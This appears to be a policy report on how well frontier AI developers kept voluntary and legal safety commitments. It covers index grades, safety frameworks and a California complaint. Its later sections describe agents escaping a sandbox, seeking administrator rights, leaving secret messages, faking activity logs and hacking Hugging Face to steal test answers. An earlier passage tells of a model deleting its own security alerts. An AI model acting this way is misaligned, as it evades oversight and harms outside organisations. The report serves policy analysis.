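Until the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, almost all of frontier developers' safety promises were voluntary. Two sets of promises, made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, were specific enough for outsiders to check. Companies had a mixed record of keeping them, and were most reliable when a promise was easy to keep and everyone could see whether they had kept it.

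### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

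Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each one to all sixteen companies, for a total of 480 judgements. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76 percent of the judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

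The average score was 52 percent in the journal's abstract and 53 percent in the final paper's results. OpenAI came first by meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple came last with four (13 percent). The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent according to the abstract, and eleven of them scored zero.

### How one score came about

One of the three indicators for weight security comes from a promise to set up "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it had published evidence of a programme that covered its models or AI services.

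Anthropic got the point for insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to customers, but it did not get the point because it had not said that it protects its own AI systems this way. OpenAI did not get the point either, although the researchers cited a news article about it hiring someone to investigate its own employees. It met the other two indicators, so it scored 67 percent for weight security.

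In the study's detailed tables, Palantir gets all three points by default because the researchers did not believe that it develops frontier models. But the 17 percent average counts Palantir as a zero. With the default points, the average rises to 23 percent and ten companies score zero instead of eleven.

The study measures what companies disclose. A company gets the point for describing a programme, without anyone inspecting it, but scores zero if it keeps an excellent programme secret. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to explain their security in detail. The 17 percent figure therefore does not show how many companies protected their models.

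Some scores may also be too generous. The researchers credited OpenAI with a "bug bounty" that paid outsiders for finding flaws in its models. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that the bounty excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the article, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a weak form. The wording was so loose that a bounty excluding many kinds of model flaw arguably still complied.

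### What the differences between companies suggest

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The first group's two-month head start explains little of this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's businesses better. Signing early seems to have made little difference in itself, since Inflection signed in July but scored only 37 percent. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, and averaged 74 percent.

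No company faced a legal penalty for breaking these commitments, yet the companies' scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent. Weak enforcement applied to all of them equally, so it cannot explain that range. It might explain the low average, but the study has no comparison group of companies under enforcement, so it cannot test this.

The study's evidence ends three weeks before President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, so the revocation cannot have caused these shortfalls. Companies might have relaxed after the November 2024 election, but Transformer had already called their record patchy the summer before.

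### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to each publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), they would say which risks they considered intolerable, how they would keep risks below that level, and what they would do if a model exceeded it. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

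Four more companies joined afterwards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the original sixteen companies about a week after the deadline. It found ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and gave six of them an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-. The test was strict, because a company could publish a framework and still fail.

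Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, and the number was still twelve in December 2025 (METR, 2025). By METR's count, the companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks had not published one at all. The table is based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list.

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
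| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Reports differ on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports, as METR does, that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. But the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented.

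Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Its position had not visibly improved by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it an F for safety frameworks. Mistral may have sent a framework to the EU's AI Office under the code of practice, but that would not fulfil its promise to publish one.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic and xAI as having implemented most of their measures, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI was still working on its measures, and the institute could not tell how many of theirs Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented.

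Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer has kept its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They say this may be natural in a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The policies also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so a critic who alleges a breach has to check which version applied at the time.

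### Two models released without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and that critics saw this as a breach of the promises it had made to the White House and in Seoul.

Google had labelled the March version experimental. It published the model card on 16 April, along with a preview version that was essentially the same model, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, so it is not a neutral source, but its dates are specific. The first card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that outsiders had tested the model, but did not name them.

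In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the institute got access to the model only after its release in March, according to the TIME reporting quoted in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

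Whether Google broke its promises depends on how one reads them. The Seoul text requires a company to assess a model before deploying it, and Google says it did. The text also calls for public transparency, but it sets no deadline for reports on individual models, and companies need to consider government tests only "as appropriate". Google can therefore argue that it complied. But a report published three weeks after release doesn't help anyone decide whether the release is safe. PauseAI found that Google published further technical reports between April and June 2025, but none named the outside testers.

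OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, telling TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Two days later it released a more capable model, o3, with a system card, and in May it opened a web page for the results of its safety tests.

The July 2023 version of the White House commitments gives some support to OpenAI's reason, because it covered only models more powerful than the existing industry frontier. Google could not easily have made the same argument, since it was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model. But in both cases the company decided which releases the promise covered, and no authority could overrule it.

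### Did companies keep cheap, visible promises better?

The scores from Wang and colleagues allow a rough test. The table below shows ten of their indicators, starting with those that take little effort to meet and are easy for outsiders to see. It shows the six members of the Frontier Model Forum separately because some of the other companies have little reason to run tests for catastrophic risks.

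| What the company had to show | Forum members (of 6) | All companies (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 6 | 16 |
| Reports which uses are inappropriate | 6 | 15 |
| Includes AI systems in its bug bounty | 6 | 7 |
| Reports safety evaluations | 5 | 5 |
| Reports the results of adversarial tests | 3 | 5 |
| Limits access to model weights | 3 | 4 |
| Red-teams for every risk the White House listed | 2 | 2 |
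| Shares non-public risk information with government | 2 | 2 |
| Has an insider threat programme | 1 | 2 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 | 0 |

Apart from the last row, the pattern is as expected. Every company described its model's capabilities, which also helps with marketing, but only two showed that they had tested for all the listed dangers. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores, particularly for security, but it cannot explain those on public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish that information. All six forum members reported what their models could do, but only three reported the results of adversarial tests.

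At least one of the low red-teaming scores also reflects a test that the developer did not run. Meta told Transformer that it did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, one of the risks on the White House list. It did test for autonomous hacking, which it considered a possible precursor to self-copying.

The safety frameworks offer a second test, which secrecy cannot affect because it concerns only what companies were willing to put in writing. METR found that all twelve frameworks describe some form of oversight, which commits a company to little. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development, although the Seoul signatories had promised to halt both if they could not control the risk. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI left out the conditions for halting development. Several of the companies that did pledge to pause have since weakened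 or withdrawn the pledge.

Neither test proves that a lack of penalties caused the difference. Companies may have kept the easy promises because they wanted to do those things anyway, in which case enforcement would matter mainly for the hard ones. Companies also did not always keep promises that were easy and visible. Writing a safety framework is far easier than delaying a model, and anyone can see whether a company has published one, but by METR's count eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a full framework.

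## Did developers do more once duties became law?

Developers published fuller safety documents as the Californian and European deadlines approached, and some cover dangers that earlier ones left out. There is much less evidence that the companies tested their models more carefully. The evidence also comes from a short period of weak enforcement. The most useful comparison ended in June 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for five months. The EU's duties had applied for ten months by then, but no one had the power to fine a developer for breaching them.

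### New documents before the deadlines

Anthropic explained how it would comply with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and said it was keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the EU's enforcement powers began. The document is both OpenAI's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

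The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also released fuller frameworks as the deadlines neared. Meta added provisions on loss of control, which the version METR compared in December 2025 lacked. Google DeepMind added manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. However, METR found both subjects in a version of Google's framework that was public before SB 53 took effect. Google may have added them to prepare for SB 53, to follow the EU code, which covers manipulation, or for its own reasons.

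Neither law led any company in the index to adopt its first framework. All five companies with a framework in July 2026 had one before SB 53 took effect, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none. This is an example of the selection problem, since California required something that the large American developers already did. In December, Anthropic described much of its compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

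The record on whistleblower policies is similar. The December edition of the index noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and Anthropic had done so by June 2026. Of the other eight companies, only OpenAI had published one. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not require companies to publish their policies, so it can at most have encouraged Anthropic to do so. A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. The index's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

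SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February, the same week it released the model, whereas some reports in spring 2025 were late or missing. But one report published on time is weak evidence that the law made a difference, because OpenAI had also published o3's system card on time that spring, when no law required it.

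### Two editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index comes closest to a before-and-after study. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the December 2025 edition on 8 November, about eight weeks before SB 53 took effect, and for the July 2026 edition on 3 June.

For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on the eight companies from December, plus Mistral. They used public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged these grades on a scale that runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

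The table shows how the grades of the five American companies changed from December to July in the four domains closest to the new duties.

| | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ to B- | B to C+ | B- to B | A- to B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ to C+ | B to C+ | C+ to C | B to B- |
| **Google DeepMind** | C+ to C | C+ to C+ | C- to C- | C to B- |
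| **Meta** | D+ to C- | D to D+ | D to D+ | D- to D+ |
| **xAI** | D+ to D | D to D- | D to F | C to D |

SB 53's central duty concerns safety frameworks, where two companies' grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. The risk assessment grades, which reflect the tests companies actually ran on their leading models, are more discouraging. Both Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model the index assessed. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

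Anthropic's better grade for its framework is hard to interpret because the company dropped its promise to pause in the same period. Reviewers liked the framework's detailed definitions and thresholds and its provisions for outside review, but one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A framework can evidently get a better grade by adding detail even as it loses its hardest commitment. Google DeepMind had also weakened its pause commitments, and reviewers criticised it as well for having no outside audit and no clear authority to make safety decisions.

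Several things besides the law could have moved these grades. Two of the eight experts on the December panel, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had left by July, and Robert Trager had joined. Not every expert graded every domain, so one change of reviewer could noticeably shift an average. A small change in score can also change the letter grade, as when OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and its grade in the results table dropped from C+ to C.

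Meta did not answer the survey in December but did in July, while xAI did the reverse. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so these changes may account for part of Meta's rise and xAI's fall in that domain. The institute also gave the July reviewers a summary of the American state laws, which could have raised their expectations. Models had become more dangerous since December, so reviewers might reasonably have given the same precautions a lower grade.

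The Chinese companies can serve as a rough control for a stricter panel, since California's law was not aimed at them. Their overall scores fell by an average of 0.30 points, against 0.08 for the five American companies. If the panel became stricter, the American companies did better than expected, and SB 53 might be one reason. But the comparison covers only three Chinese companies and five American ones, and the result for frameworks goes the other way. Alibaba rose from F to D- in that domain without publishing a framework.

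### Does legal force make promises narrower?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is voluntary, while SB 53 requires the company to follow its Frontier Governance Framework. Comparing the two documents can therefore check whether a developer promises less when its promises are legally binding.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm that counts as severe** | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
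| **Main risks** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| **If the model is too dangerous** | Halt development at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy until further safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

Legal force broadened the range of dangers OpenAI promised to address. The thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and are far lower than those OpenAI had chosen for itself. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion risks outside the Preparedness Framework, but a year later manipulation was one of the four main risks in its compliance document. The EU code requires companies to cover manipulation, though SB 53 does not.

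Anthropic's compliance framework likewise covers more risks than its voluntary policy. According to Anthropic, the thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it introduced the framework in December 2025, so it may have added that risk later to satisfy the EU code. Meta, which refused to sign the code, had still not tested for manipulation when the July index closed.

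The pattern has exceptions. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had all signed the code's safety chapter, but in December 2025 METR did not list manipulation among the main risks in their published policies. They may have sent the AI Office a fuller document. OpenAI did treat manipulation as a main risk, but it set no capability tiers for it, although it set three for each of its other main risks. It called its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

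OpenAI's binding promise about what to do with a model that is too dangerous is narrower than its voluntary one. The top cybersecurity tier in the compliance document describes nearly the same abilities as the Critical threshold in the voluntary document, which requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. The compliance document allows development to continue if the remaining risk is acceptable. This may imply that OpenAI must otherwise stop, but the document contains no explicit promise to do so. It also covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

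This difference mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra. The clause that called for a halt was in the voluntary document, so OpenAI took one of its costliest safety measures of the year under a promise that SB 53 probably did not make binding.

The compliance document is vague in places too. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, whereas the EU code requires independent testing unless an exception applies. The voluntary framework was already vague before the law. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions it demands, encourages or merely allows in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, and concluded that it guarantees no safety measures at all. One weakness is that OpenAI's leadership may reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group.

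Anthropic is a clearer example of a developer dropping a promise that the law did not require it to keep. In December 2025 it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their transparency practices. Two months later, it openly removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy but kept its compliance framework. The theory of weak enforcement predicts that a company would keep a legal duty and drop a voluntary one. But pausing would also have been far more burdensome than publishing, which could explain the result equally well.

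The same difficulty affects other comparisons within a company. SB 53 covers risks from internal use, but does not require outside testing before employees use a model widely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose anything on this point, so the others may have done no better.

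### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 depended on one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published its compliance document in February 2026, so the Midas Project based its allegation on the framework. The row covers models with High cybersecurity capability, such as the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at that level.

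OpenAI's safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The column explaining the risk describes a model that can bypass the company's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both abilities, and that this model lacked long-range autonomy.

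The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, because the condition does not appear in the column listing OpenAI's obligations. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape control. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, as Nolan reported. SB 53 would have allowed that, but OpenAI instead explained its interpretation in the system card released with the model.

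The test results do not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The system card reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for the previous Codex model, and that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate set of tests by the security company Irregular.

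OpenAI treated this uncertainty differently for cybersecurity and autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule this out. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the dispute would probably not have arisen.

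In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official ruling on the complaint is publicly known. His later actions concerned other conduct. In August he announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with Californian law more broadly. In November he sued OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the lawsuit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards.

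The complaint came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that had read published documents, not from a state inspection. The advocacy group ARI expected the law to work roughly this way in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). SB 53 gave the Midas Project a legal reason, which it had previously lacked, for OpenAI to follow its own text. OpenAI had to defend its reading in public but did not have to change the model or delay the release.

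A similar complaint would be harder to make now, because the compliance document, which OpenAI has designated as its framework under SB 53, does not contain the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards. There is no evidence that OpenAI left the requirement out because of the complaint, but outsiders now have less to enforce. OpenAI still promises in the document to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, and it lists loss of control as a main risk. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released Astra without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

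### Companies in different places and under the same law

Mistral's record suggests that strict law on paper is not enough to make developers careful. The company is based in the EU and signed the whole code of practice, but it came last in the July index, with 0.33 points out of 4.3. Part of this low score may reflect secrecy, since Mistral did not answer the survey and the code lets companies send the AI Office documents that the public never sees. But Mistral also did poorly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run themselves.

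Mistral's result is weak evidence about enforcement, however, because the index closed two months before the Commission could fine anyone. It is better evidence that a legal duty without penalties does not make a reluctant company careful. Mistral also has no earlier grade for comparison, since the December index did not include it.

Meta refused to sign the code but improved anyway, moving from sixth place to fourth. It ran more tests, and its bug bounties now cover catastrophic risks. The AI Act and SB 53 still applied to it. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted after a change of leadership. SB 53 and the new leadership could both have contributed to the improvement, and the grades don't show how much each did.

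Chinese companies work under binding rules, but none at the national level explicitly addresses the catastrophic risks that Western safety frameworks cover. Companies may have to register their algorithms and complete a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public, and they must label AI-generated content. Penalties include suspension of the service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, a higher percentage than the EU's.

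The grades partly match this division. Alibaba and Z.ai both got an F for risk assessment, where the indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities. Both got a C- for current harms, a domain that includes watermarking and benchmark results, while Meta got a D- and xAI got an F. This is consistent with companies doing what their own government enforces. But DeepSeek, which is under the same Chinese rules as Alibaba and Z.ai, got only a D- for current harms, and good benchmark results may be due more to engineering than to law.

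SB 53 has not made American companies alike either. Anthropic's lead over xAI grew during the law's first five months, from 1.5 points in December to 2 points in July. This result depends heavily on xAI, which had skipped the survey and drawn criticism after its Grok chatbot generated sexual images of minors. Among the other four companies, the range narrowed from 1.57 points to 1.34 because Meta improved.

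Each company has to follow only its own framework, so practices can vary somewhat even if the law is working as written. The American companies also omit some of the same measures that no law requires, such as human uplift trials. But they differ in how much they do voluntarily. Anthropic publishes both its models' standing instructions and a detailed account of how they should behave, OpenAI publishes only the account of behavior, and Google DeepMind and Meta publish neither. SB 53 doesn't require either document, so it can't be the reason Anthropic publishes both.

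## Why did the new state laws not cover the Hugging Face breach?

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Officials can enforce only what a law requires, and SB 53's reporting duty is narrow.

### What happened, and who disclosed it

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and placed the models in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might store the answers to the test. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack a real company.

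Agents in separate tests started leaving messages for each other in May, and some tried to gain administrator rights over OpenAI's systems, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. On 4 July their changes caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the rights, fixed the system and continued training, but within days the agents built a new message board. Between 9 and 13 July they carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

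The public learned about this in stages:

- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses that an autonomous AI agent has broken into its systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI reveals that its own models were responsible.
- 30 July: Anthropic reports that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Meta later finds similar incidents.
- 5 August: OpenAI researchers describe the earlier message boards and the outage at a security conference.
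- 26 August: OpenAI publishes a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish a 91-page analysis, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

### The definition, element by element

Of the three state frontier laws, only California's was in force in July. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms. Their shorter reporting deadlines make no difference if the event is not reportable.

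Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. One covers death or injury caused by stealing or tampering with a model's weights, and another covers death or injury caused by a loss of control. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents did the kind of thing legislators feared, but they injured nobody. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models or applications.

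The remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena were undecided about whether the agents' behavior was deceptive. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but perhaps they were just using every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company knew then whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception more likely.

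KQED reads the exception for evaluations as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside it, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. If the exception covered everything a model did during any test, developers would hardly ever have to report deception by an unreleased model.

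The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that better hacking skills make an agent's actions potentially more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI. Stealing test answers is also far less serious than causing mass casualties. Someone could reply that a much worse attack might begin with hundreds of agents coordinating out of their developer's sight. Both positions are reasonable, so a company that preferred not to report could have made a reasonable case for that choice.

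Arnold and Llerena mainly object that, under the laws' definition, a developer must report an incident to the state only after concluding that a model deceived it or that the risk has grown. A developer often cannot tell either until somebody has investigated, and an incident report is meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report anything unexpected that shows advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or that exposes a failure of safety or security.

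### The state's defence of a narrow rule

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local does not report which condition he thought the attack failed to meet. The background paper for the hearing described reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out the category for deception, the only one that could have applied to the attack.

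The office later defended the rule by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a sensible aim, since an office that received a report of every stolen password would struggle to find the important ones. But a rule could exclude stolen passwords and still cover agents that escape their developer's control. Such a rule would probably produce a manageable number of reports. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The true number is surely higher, but even several hundred short reports a year would not overwhelm a state agency.

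Even if the law had covered the attack, the public might have learned very little from the required report. Arnold and Llerena describe that report as little more than a date and a brief summary. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before a 15-day deadline could have expired.

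### What voluntary disclosure left out

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which no law required. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at the company's offices. METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026). Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy found the restrictions surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its first two days of access proved insufficient.

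The investigation was restricted to the period from 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week, so it missed the activity in May. The investigators also left out the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Mission Local, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problems.

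These limits left open whether OpenAI had any warning before the outage. The Center for AI Safety says no humans noticed the agents' messages before then, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If OpenAI ignored warnings for two months, the breach was a failure of management as well as of the sandbox. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the outside report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

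Outside investigators may also hesitate to press a company that controls their access, while an official with a subpoena depends less on the company's goodwill. In October a METR employee, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

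### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The text of the vetoed bill provides good but not conclusive support for his view.

SB 1047 listed several ways an incident could demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both describe the breach well. The bill did not require deception or injury, and its definition had no exception for evaluations.

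SB 1047 would have removed most of the obstacles to requiring a report, but OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers did not demonstrably make a critical harm more likely, since critical harms were disasters such as mass casualties. A developer could make much the same argument about catastrophic risk under SB 53.

The bill might have made its biggest difference before the attack. It required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. OpenAI knew on 4 July that its agents had obtained administrator rights. If that counted as a safety incident, the company would have had to report it to the attorney general by 7 July, two days before the agents began hacking on the open internet. State officials would probably not have acted in time to stop them, but writing the report might have led OpenAI to examine what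 its agents were doing more closely before it continued training.

### A narrow duty is not the same as weak enforcement

If the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack to California, a bigger fine or more staff in the attorney general's office would not have led it to do so. The missing report is therefore poor evidence that developers neglect duties when nobody enforces them. OpenAI broke no clear reporting rule and still told the public about the attack, though Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

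Weak enforcement better describes what happened with SB 53's duties to follow a framework and not to mislead the public. These duties applied throughout the summer, whether or not anyone was hurt, but the state had no inspectors to check compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

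Each problem needs its own remedy. A wider definition would require developers to report more of what they notice, but OpenAI says it learned of this attack from Hugging Face. Stricter monitoring or outside inspection might have revealed the attack sooner, but under the current definition the company would still not have had to report the findings.

### The attorney general's case

Attorney General Rob Bonta could rely on broader laws even if the attack did not count as a critical safety incident. When discussing his investigation, he named state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting.

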